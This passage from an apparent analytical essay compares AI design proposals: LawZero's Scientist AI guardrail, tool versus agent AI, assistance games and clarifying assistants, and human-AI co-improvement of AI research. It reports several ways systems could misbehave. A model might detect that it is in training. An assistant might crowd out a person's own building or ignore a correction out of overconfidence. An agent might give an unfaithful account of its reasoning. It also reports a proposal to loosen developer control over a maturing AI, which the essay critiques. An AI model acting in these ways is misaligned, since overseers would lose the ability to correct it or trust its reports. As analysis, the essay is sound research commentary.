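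The assumption is also hard to test. In the bands that matter most, the starting share describes untrained networks that happen to be about as accurate as trained ones, and these are so rare that nobody can collect a useful sample. The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar training error. Finding many would refute the assumption, but it could still be false if the search found none.

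The paper also has a simpler result that does not depend on the limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computing power, the predictor gets arbitrarily close to the ideal average, so it is safe if a guardrail using that average is safe. That condition is not guaranteed either, because small increases in risk can compound. If each of 50 approved actions raised the odds of harm by 10 per cent, together they could multiply the odds by more than 100.

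The theorem does not cover misuse of an honest predictor, dangers that the data do not reveal, or isolated mistakes. It also leaves out data chosen to steer the predictor, groups of interacting predictors, and agents that developers build on top of a predictor. It does not show that the predictor reports everything its network has learned. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

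Misuse is a large exception. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. He also said that anyone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail.

### Money, time and missing results

LawZero has published theory but little evidence that its design works. Its research page lists no results from a Scientist AI prototype. The page does include an experiment in which existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. One of the disturbances imitated a common training technique, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training. This result supports Bengio's worry about current systems but doesn't show that his alternative is better.

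LawZero had raised US$30 million by its launch and more than US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). The Canadian government later signed a letter of intent to support it (The Logic, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). On September 16, 2026, LawZero announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

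A frontier model would cost billions, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, and even the full amount would fall well short of that. Wiblin also says that Scientist AI could reuse most of today's techniques and data, and need not cost more to train than an ordinary model. But the design calls for starting with a random network instead of an existing language model, so LawZero would need a government, a company or very rich donors to pay for frontier-scale training.

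Critics also fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Bengio told Wiblin that it would need a lot of engineering over the next year or two, while companies keep improving their agents. He thinks competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might gamble on a different design, and Bengio called that plausible.

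The predictor could be useful sooner if it were first used as a guardrail, because companies could add it to agents they already have. It would help less if it became much less capable than those agents. A weak program can check a strong program's proof, but it can't judge whether a piece of code will harm a hospital without understanding what the code does. Bengio's other answer is that even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it gives no reason to expect the research to succeed in time.

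A small experiment could answer some of these doubts. Researchers could train two models on the same text with equal computing power, one to predict the next word and the other by LawZero's method. They could then ask both models about widely repeated falsehoods and have them judge agents' proposed actions, including some designed to fool them. If LawZero's model were as accurate overall and missed fewer harmful actions, companies would have a practical reason to adopt the method. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper first test, which is to retrain an existing language model on the sorted data.

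### Building an agent from the predictor

Until recently, the main practical objection to Scientist AI was that customers want agents. Bengio conceded to Wiblin that he had put too much emphasis on the system's lack of agency. He now plans to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to meet both the user's goal and a safety goal. Software would then choose an action based on the answers. Bengio says modified training can give this agent the same kind of guarantee as the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such extensions as current research and says the published safety case does not cover them.

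Choosing actions this way requires a more accurate predictor than answering questions does. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates one harmful plan in 10,000 as safe. A person who asks about five plans will probably not encounter an error, but a program that considers a million harmful plans will find about a hundred that look safe. If harmful shortcuts are often the quickest way to the goal, the program will tend to choose one of them. The safety paper describes a similar problem with defining harm, and says that a definition that could withstand this kind of search would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. According to the paper, its predictor can work with an imperfect definition, but an agent that searches for plans may not be able to.

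### Whether tools stay tools

People have argued about this choice for more than a decade. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. He argued that a very intelligent system could work the same way, recommending actions and explaining its reasons without carrying out the actions itself.

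The writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. One reason is that waiting for human approval slows tools down. Suppose a tool takes one minute to make a plan and a person takes nine minutes to approve it. Making the tool ten times as fast cuts the total only from 10 minutes to 9.1, whereas an agent that needs no approval goes from one minute to six seconds. Gwern also argued that agency makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, so it may make better predictions than a system built only to predict.

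The hospital example supports the second argument. The predictor would block a useful patch until somebody thought to run ten trials, while an agent could run them itself. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues respond that people can use a predictor's probabilities to design good experiments, so scientific discovery does not require an agent. This approach would recover much of the benefit, though more slowly if people have to carry out each step.

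*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly predicts that tools will naturally develop toward agency because complex tasks require a system to adapt under uncertainty. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence.

Whether Scientist AI counts as a tool depends on how much the components around its predictor do. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) defines an oracle, a system that answers questions, as agentic if it breaks a goal into parts, asks itself intermediate questions, revises its plan and decides when to stop, even if it has no access to the outside world. A predictor that answers one question at a time would not meet this definition, but a system that combines it with an Explainer and code that keeps asking questions until a problem is solved might. Bengio and colleagues accept this possibility, and aim to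 keep the agency out of the predictor and in code that people can read and audit.

Gwern's forecast about what companies would build has been right so far, and Bengio partly concedes the point in his new plan. Karnofsky could still be right that many jobs don't need an agent. A doctor, for example, may only want to know the probability that a drug will work. The case for tools is weakest where winning depends on speed, as in share trading or defense against hackers.

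### An adviser without goals

LawZero does not claim to be building a partner. *The Case for Scientist AI* calls the predictor "very much not an assistant model", because it is not trained to hold a conversation. It can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but the principle has no effect on its answers. People would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. In the housing dispute, both sides could consult the same forecasts without suspecting that the predictor had a goal of getting the flats built.

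This is close to the partnership Licklider described, in which people set the goals and judge the results. But the predictor would be less useful to someone who did not know what to ask. Engelbart's architect could use it to estimate how likely a window is to throw glare onto the road, but would have to think of the question first. Developers could automate such questions, but they would then be deciding what the architect should care about.

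An honest predictor should be less likely than today's chatbots to confirm a user's delusions. But it would do little to stop people from handing over their decisions, since they can obey a probability as easily as a flattering chatbot. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) uses a mathematical model to describe how even a person who starts out in charge could end up carrying out a tool's plans, if they are unsure of their goals and have a powerful tool to rely on. Taking back control is then difficult because the tool's reasoning is too large for a person to reconstruct.

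The model applies less directly to a predictor that makes no plans. The Explainer could make the reasoning easier to follow by listing the statements behind each estimate, so that a doctor could see which one to dispute. But the predictor would treat the doctor's objection as another record of what somebody said, and would change its estimate only as far as the evidence justified. This protects it from flattery and manipulation, but a doctor with a good hunch and no data would have trouble changing the estimate.

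## Thought partners: systems designed to work with a person

*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes "thought partners", AI systems that work out what a person is trying to do, what the person already knows and where the person is mistaken, and then use this to help. LawZero's predictor, by contrast, would treat its user's opinion as one more record to explain. Licklider also wanted people and computers to think together, but Collins and colleagues add a mathematical account of how the machine could understand the person.

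### What a partner has to understand

Collins and colleagues set three requirements for a thought partner. It must understand its user, including the user's goals, false beliefs and limited time. The user must be able to understand it. And the two must share an accurate picture of the world, or at least of their task.

They doubt that more text and more human ratings will reliably produce such a system, so they want engineers to build explicit models of the user and the task. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, which weakens that argument. A better reason for explicit models today is that people can read and edit them.

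WatChat, an example of a thought partner, explains surprising behavior in computer programs. A programmer who sorts some numbers in JavaScript, for instance, may be puzzled to find 10 ahead of 9. WatChat searches for the false belief that would make this result surprising, in this case that JavaScript sorts numbers by size. By default it sorts them as text, and "1" comes before "9". The explanation can then address that belief and leave out what the programmer already knows.

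### Working out what a cook wants

Another of their examples, a system called CLIPS, infers a person's goal from words and actions. A cook says, "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?" CLIPS uses a language model to estimate how likely a person with each possible goal would be to say this. It then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

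where:

- $g$ is a possible goal, such as making pizza;
- $u$ is what the person said;
- $P(g)$ is the probability of the goal before the person spoke;
- $P(u \mid g)$ is the probability that someone with that goal would say $u$;
- $P(g \mid u)$ is the probability of the goal afterwards;
- the sum runs over every goal $g'$ on the list.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Goal | Before the request | Chance of this request | Product | After the request |
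|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Soup with fresh bread | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Salad | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Soup was more likely than pizza at first, but few people who make soup also bake the bread, so the request is evidence for pizza. The cook's actions are evidence too. If the cook now takes out mozzarella, which pizza makers do six times as often as soup makers, the probability of pizza rises to 93 per cent.

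The method has two obvious weaknesses. It needs a realistic model of how people behave, including their mistakes, which Collins and colleagues attribute to limited time, memory and attention. It also cannot infer a goal that isn't on its list. If the cook is making dumplings, which aren't on the list, the assistant will still be 70 per cent sure after the request that the cook is making pizza.

### When to ask and when to act

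Once the assistant has a probability for each goal, it has to decide whether to act on its best guess. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The reward depends on the state of the environment $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the assistant's action $a^R$, and the goal $\theta$, which only the person knows. The assistant can't do well without learning about $\theta$, so it has a reason to watch, ask and accept corrections. Chatbots have less reason to do this under the usual method of training on human ratings, because it scores one reply at a time and a direct answer often looks better than a question.

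Suppose the cook wants either tomatoes sliced for pizza (call this A) or tomatoes diced for soup, and the probability of A is 0.7. Doing the right thing is worth 10, doing the wrong thing costs 20 because it ruins the tomatoes, and asking costs 1. If the assistant acts on its best guess, it can expect

$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$$

If it asks and gets a clear answer, it can expect $10 - 1 = 9$. Acting without asking is better only if the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

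$$10p - 20(1-p) > 9, \quad\text{that is, if } p > 0.967$$

So the assistant should ask unless it is about 97 per cent sure, which means it should still ask after the mozzarella appears. The threshold is lower when a question is more disruptive. If the cook is on the phone and an interruption carries a penalty of 6, the assistant should act once it is more than 80 per cent sure.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that whether to ask also depends on how easily the cook can correct a mistake. Suppose the assistant is only drafting a shopping list. If it guesses wrong, the cook says so and it writes another, which reduces the payoff from 10 to 7. Acting at once then yields $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 7 = 9.1$, slightly more than asking. For work that people can easily undo, an ordinary agent that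 guesses and accepts corrections may be as good as a partner that asks.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant makes good use of the answer. If it did the right thing only 80 per cent of the time after asking, asking would be worth 3 instead of 9. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this assumption with questions about finance and concluded that improving what a model does after it gets an answer matters at least as much as improving the questions it asks.

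### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier researchers had solved assistance games mostly in toy settings with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of Minecraft, a block-building video game, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The person sees a blueprint of a house, while the assistant sees only what the person does. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each wrong one.

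A standard form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, failed here. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead uses a network to predict the house and the person's next action, and a search program uses those predictions to choose helpful moves. The assistant trains with a simulated person. Simulations that built as efficiently as possible predicted real players badly, so Laidlaw and colleagues used one that imitated recordings of five people and also planned ahead.

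With the simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of the house, and the person had to place or break 179 blocks instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3 per cent. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. With AssistanceZero, they needed fewer actions than when they built alone. They liked how it learned from corrections, removing similar misplaced blocks after a player broke one or two.

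The players and the assistant could only move, place blocks and break them, so the assistant could not ask questions in words. The experiment therefore supports learning from behavior and corrections but does not test conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues outline a way to extend the method to chatbots but leave it for future work. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it.

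In a footnote to their paper, they say they also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to keep the person from building so that it could do the building itself.

### Teaching language models to ask

Researchers who work with language models have concentrated on getting the models to ask users questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained a model by simulating how a conversation might continue after each possible reply, and rewarding replies that led to a good result without making the user read too much. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an AI assistant, those who used the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time than those who used models trained in the ordinary way. In simulations, instructing a model to ask questions helped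 less than this training did, and the model sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

This supports the common objection that questions slow people down, but better training can reduce the problem. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid some of the details in descriptions of photographs and rewarded a model for recovering them by asking a simulated user. The model has to learn which details matter. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalog, the wood of the table matters more than the food.

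They then asked 76 people to describe photographs so that an AI could recreate them, across 456 rounds in total. The table compares the trained model with the same model before training.

| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |

The trained model's images were also closer to the photographs. People read and wrote more but still finished sooner. However, they could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew the right answer. Somebody who wants a logo may not know what they like until they see it, and may only guess when asked about the font. In simulations where the trained model could choose when to stop, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details.

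REVOIR, a program by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, uses a language model without training it further. The model lists what the user might mean, generates answers the user might give to possible questions, and estimates how much each answer would improve the result. REVOIR asks a question only when the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The researchers tested it on household tasks like cooking an omelet for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. It met 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model specially trained to ask questions met 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

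They also found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions when they had more time to think. The agents apparently used the extra time to improve their answers to the request as they had understood it. These were small commercial models, but the result is a reason to doubt that better reasoning alone will lead agents to learn to consult people.

Users also differ in how much they mind being asked questions. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that takes a penalty for each question as an input and adjusts its behavior accordingly, even for penalties not used in training. A cook on the phone could set a high penalty. But someone in a hurry may set it too high before a decision they will regret, so an assistant that buys plane tickets should probably make a minimum number of checks whatever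 the setting.

### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

Another way to avoid interruptions is to help without finding out the person's goal. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train a coding assistant to increase its user's empowerment, which they define as the influence of a person's actions on what happens next. In mathematical terms it is the mutual information between the two:

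$$\mathcal{E} = I(a^H; s^+ \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a^H$ is the person's next action and $s^+$ is a future state. Suppose a person is equally likely to press either of two buttons. The choice carries one bit of information about what happens next if each button opens a different door, and none if both open the same door.

A predictable line of code carries little information about the programmer's choices, so Ellis and colleagues train the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Their method estimates how likely each continuation was in existing code. If the next four pieces of a program have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the first three have a joint probability of 0.68, and all four have a joint probability of 0.21. With a threshold of one half, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and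 leave the fourth to the programmer.

Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Fourteen preferred the empowerment assistant. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and they were about half as long. By these figures, each programmer accepted on average about 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other's, so much of the benefit came from making fewer suggestions.

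The study shows that people found the assistant less annoying, but it does not show that they could do more afterwards. Predictability is also an imperfect guide to what people should do themselves, because the lines a beginner most needs to practice are often the most predictable.

Giving one person more influence can take it from somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team unable to meet. In the paper's simulated grids, an assistant moves boxes to help a user while a bystander pursues other goals. When the assistant tried only to empower the user, the bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated grids, depending on the set-up. This is the same kind of harm as phantom restaurant bookings. Giving the assistant a different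 objective changed the rate a great deal in the same grids, so the harm isn't inevitable.

### Agents that people can inspect and talk to

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build systems in which people and agents work together before they build fully autonomous agents. Autonomous agents invent facts, misread vague instructions and leave nobody clearly responsible for harm. A person working with the agent could correct its errors, clarify the instructions and take responsibility.

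Agents have become much more reliable since Zou and colleagues wrote this in June 2025, so their argument about invented facts is weaker now. Their argument about vague instructions has held up better, because even a flawless agent can't know which of two reasonable meanings a person intended. Their point about responsibility can work against the person, who may be blamed for something they had no practical way to check. Zou and colleagues also acknowledge that existing evaluations often don't measure how much time and effort the person puts in.

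Unger and Narayanan turned the same idea into a research program in October 2026. They object that developers judge agents only by the final result. They want "white-box agents" that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can step in. For example, an agent estimating the cost of a bridge could show the steel price it assumed. An engineer who knows the price has risen could update it and let the agent redo the rest.

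Such agents need training data on how people work as well as on what they produce. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, without any sketches or revisions, may be able to produce another painting but can't discuss how to make one. Software developers have public archives that record every change to a program, while lawyers and doctors have nothing comparable. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, where coding agents learned to produce programs in machine code that no one could read. They think programmers would find such agents dystopian, because people could use the programs but not work on them. They want every profession to have an equivalent of readable source code.

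Companies already collect this kind of data, often to automate the work it describes. Unger and Narayanan's examples include Meta, which records its employees' keystrokes. Such data could train an agent that shows its steps to a lawyer or one that replaces the lawyer, so collecting it doesn't determine which kind of AI companies will build.

Visible steps are useful only if someone looks at them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of current agents makes oversight difficult, and that developers should take the needs of the people who check an agent as seriously as the agent's abilities. A list of the three assumptions most likely to change the result could help an engineer more than a list of 400 steps. An agent may also give a plausible account of its reasoning that differs from how it reached its answer. Such an account is much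 harder to check than a cited source or a calculation.

Unger and Narayanan also want agents that are fast enough for conversation. They observe that if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, people would at best be delegating work to that colleague. Ten exchanges at that pace take more than three hours, while at ten seconds each they take less than two minutes. With a slow agent, people have good reason to put everything into one request and wait, even if they would rather work step by step. But many models give better answers when they think for longer. An agent could work on the hard parts in the background while it keeps talking, but the person would then make decisions before the best answers arrived.

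### A partner with its own goals

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) propose a partnership between equals, unlike an assistance game, in which the assistant has no wishes of its own. They argue that an AGI may become a "subject", with its own intentions, norms, continuous identity and direct knowledge of its own thoughts, and that people would then have to negotiate with it. To prepare, they suggest "autonomy-supporting parenting", in which developers gradually reduce their control over a maturing AI. They fear that permanent control would be unjust and might provoke the rebellion it is meant to prevent.

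The moral concern is reasonable if such a subject ever exists, but the proposal depends on recognizing one. Mossakowski and Grass concede that outsiders cannot verify direct self-knowledge and suggest looking for signs such as consistent cooperation and good judgment in new moral dilemmas. A system that wanted more freedom would have a reason to display those signs whether or not it was a subject. Developers who misjudged a system might not be able to take back control of it. The other designs in this section avoid this risk because people remain in charge of the goals.

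### Manipulation and overconfidence

A system that models its user's beliefs can also use that model against the user. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that models of people can help to "mislead, surveil, or manipulate" them. In their storytelling example, the system predicts what an audience will infer from each event and arranges the events to produce a plot twist. A shop could use the same method to arrange true facts so that a customer concludes an expensive insurance policy is necessary.

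Laidlaw and colleagues reply that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on the person's real goal rather than their approval. This is an advantage over training on ratings. But a developer still writes the reward, and could add the company's sales to it without changing the model of the user. One safeguard would be to let people see and edit the system's model of them, which is easier when that model is explicit, as Collins and colleagues favor. For example, a customer could delete an entry recording that she buys more when she is anxious.

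Overconfidence is a danger even when the developer is honest. In the tomato example, the assistant stops asking once it is 97 per cent sure. If it is 98 per cent sure but right only 80 per cent of the time, it acts without asking and earns an average of 4, instead of the 9 it would have earned by asking.

An extremely confident assistant may disregard a correction. Suppose the cook says, "I'm making soup." Nine in ten people who want soup would say this, and one in 200 people who want pizza would say it by mistake. An assistant that was 99 per cent sure of pizza would now put soup at 65 per cent. An assistant that was 99.99 per cent sure would put soup at only 2 per cent, treat the remark as a mistake and keep slicing.

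This matters because some researchers hope that assistance games will keep much more powerful systems under control. Laidlaw and colleagues cite one of their co-authors, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued in 2019 that such games could be the core of a solution. But if a system defers to people only because it is unsure what they want, it will defer less as it learns their wishes. Developers could make it assume that people sometimes change their minds, which would keep it from becoming nearly certain. They could also require it to obey an instruction to stop however sure it is, as Microsoft's draft code does. Such a rule would protect people's right to make their own decisions, including bad ones.

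### A fair comparison with ordinary agents

So far these designs have mostly outperformed weak baselines. M R and colleagues compared their model with its untrained version, and Ellis and colleagues compared theirs with a small untrained model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included reasoning agents in their comparison, but they simulated the users. In late 2026, the practical alternative to these designs is a strong agent that does the whole job in minutes and then accepts corrections.

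Researchers could turn one strong model into three versions: an ordinary agent, a partner trained to ask questions when they are worth the interruption, and an agent that shows its steps and lets people change them. They could randomly assign people to one version for planning a kitchen renovation or analyzing survey data. Some participants would start with a clear goal and others with only a rough idea. The researchers would measure the time participants spent reading, answering and correcting, and ask them a week later whether they had got what they wanted. They would also plant errors in the visible steps, see who caught them, and have everyone do a similar task without AI. Anyone else affected by the result would rate it too.

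The partners should do best on work where mistakes are serious and hard to undo. If the ordinary agent did just as well on that work in less total time, the case for training models to ask questions would be weak. If it did better only on work that people could easily correct, companies would have reason to use both kinds. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether stronger agents get better at guessing what people want. If they did, questions would become less useful, but people might still want to make some decisions themselves. To find out, the researchers could tell participants how often the agent guessed right and let them choose which decisions to make themselves.

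## Co-improvement: people and AI doing AI research together

A thought partner could also work with the people who build AI, helping them design its own successor. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, argue that developers should aim for this partnership, which they call co-improvement, instead of AI that improves itself. They expect it to lead to superintelligence faster and more safely. AI companies have since published enough data on their own research to test part of the claim about speed, but there is much less evidence on safety.

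### Two ways to improve an AI

Self-improvement means AI improving AI systems with little or no human involvement. Weston and Foerster point out that a mild form of it has existed since the field began, because a training program adjusts a model's weights while people decide everything else. Newer models also write some of their own training data and grade their own answers. The most extreme version would be a system that rewrites its own code and designs a series of more capable successors.

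In co-improvement, people build the first AI system and then work with it on later ones. Weston and Foerster want people and AI to share every major research activity, including choosing problems, building benchmarks, inventing methods, designing and running experiments, analyzing errors, developing safety methods and writing up results. Suppose a model often forgets instructions from early in a long conversation. A self-improving system would retrain and test itself until its score rose. A researcher and a co-improving system would first discuss whether this was the failure most worth fixing. They would then agree on a test, divide up the experiments and look together at the conversations that still went wrong. The researcher should also learn from the work. Weston and Foerster call the goal "co-superintelligence", in which AI also raises people's abilities beyond their present level.

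Many AI researchers would say they already work like this. Weston and Foerster answer that models became good at coding because developers put a lot of effort into coding, and that research collaboration needs its own benchmarks and training data. The experiments that trained models to ask better questions support this on a small scale. Foerster has also worked on the rival approach. He helped develop The AI Scientist, a 2024 system meant to automate research from the first idea to the finished paper. He and Weston now say the goal should be better research rather than more papers.

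### After the partnership succeeds

Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, as the approach they reject would. They also imagine a world in which people are "always a necessary" part of decisions. These expectations are hard to reconcile, because a system that can improve itself does not need people for that work, so they would stay involved only if somebody chose to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues' warning about people who are no longer needed applies here, and Weston and Foerster do not explain what would stop a company from dropping its human researchers once it has such a system.

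The partnership could still greatly affect what kind of system emerges. People who had worked on every version would have helped choose its values and safety tests, and would have had many chances to change direction. But this makes co-improvement a better-supervised route to autonomous AI, which will not satisfy critics who object to autonomous AI itself.

### What the laboratories measured

Weston and Foerster claim that people and AI together will make faster progress than AI alone, because each is good at different things. Most of the public data instead measure whether researchers are faster with AI than without it, which is an easier question to answer.

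OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

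EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates OpenAI published in November of the share of tasks that agents completed with no human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to give to agents, so these percentages don't measure how much of OpenAI's research AI does. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI describes people as "still central to AI development".

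Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* grades research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Its model Claude studied how people and AI had done them, and a separate Claude model graded them. By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and did none of it entirely alone. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least collaborative.

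Most of Anthropic's research in August was therefore a form of co-improvement, if Claude graded it fairly. But at the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. The growth of AI-led work suggests that collaboration may be a step toward automation.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, falling to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.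 On the 1.9 estimate, Anthropic would have sped up by about a fifth without AI.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had complained in *When AI Builds AI* that knowledge of the subject depends on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Even with better data, these measurements couldn't show whether people and AI working together are faster than AI alone, because no laboratory runs without people.

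### The cost of waiting for people

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic. Gwern argued that this kind of delay would put tools at a disadvantage, and a formula called Amdahl's law gives its size. If people's steps take a share $h$ of the original time and AI makes everything else $k$ times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

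$$S = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{k}}$$

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, including 20 days of decisions and review that people still do. If AI does the other 80 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days. Even an infinitely fast AI could not get it below 20 days. An autonomous system that skipped the human steps would finish in 8 days.

Waiting for people is worthwhile only if they prevent enough wasted work. Even if every joint project succeeded, the autonomous system would be faster on average unless more than 71 per cent of its projects failed. That calculation assumes that recognizing a failed project takes no time or effort, which is realistic only for work that is easy to check. In practice, people can also review one project while AI works on another, so the delay matters less.

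Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses similar reasoning to argue that faster coding raises research output much less when other steps remain slow, though some of his colleagues disagree. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR itself found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### Choosing experiments

Experts might save time by choosing better experiments than AI does. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) of P-Zero Research tested this in *TasteVal* with eight AI research tasks they created, such as selecting training data for a language model. A human expert or an AI model chose the experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

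The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time, needing about 17 hours to get a result that took the best expert 40. The estimate is rough because there were only eight tasks, and the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

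This is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI needs an expert's judgment to do research quickly. But it covers only part of that judgment, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and provided a quick, reliable score. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two older models fell by about half, though the drop could be due to chance and they did not test people under the same conditions. The models also rarely proposed anything new. None of the 540 AI submissions Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component, but neither did the experts' submissions.

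One thing the strongest experts did better was to measure how much results varied between identical runs before they started, and then ignore improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. An expert with this habit might help Opus 5.5 do better than it could alone.

Nobody knows whether that would happen, because Jaffe and Sherburn did not let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret them. Adding a joint team to TasteVal would directly test Weston and Foerster's claim about speed. The team would also have to justify its cost. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost \$282, while an expert's run cost \$9,123, mostly salary. Adding five hours of an expert's time, at the study's rate of \$119 an hour, would raise the cost of an AI run to \$877. For about the same money, a laboratory could run the AI three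 times and keep the best result.

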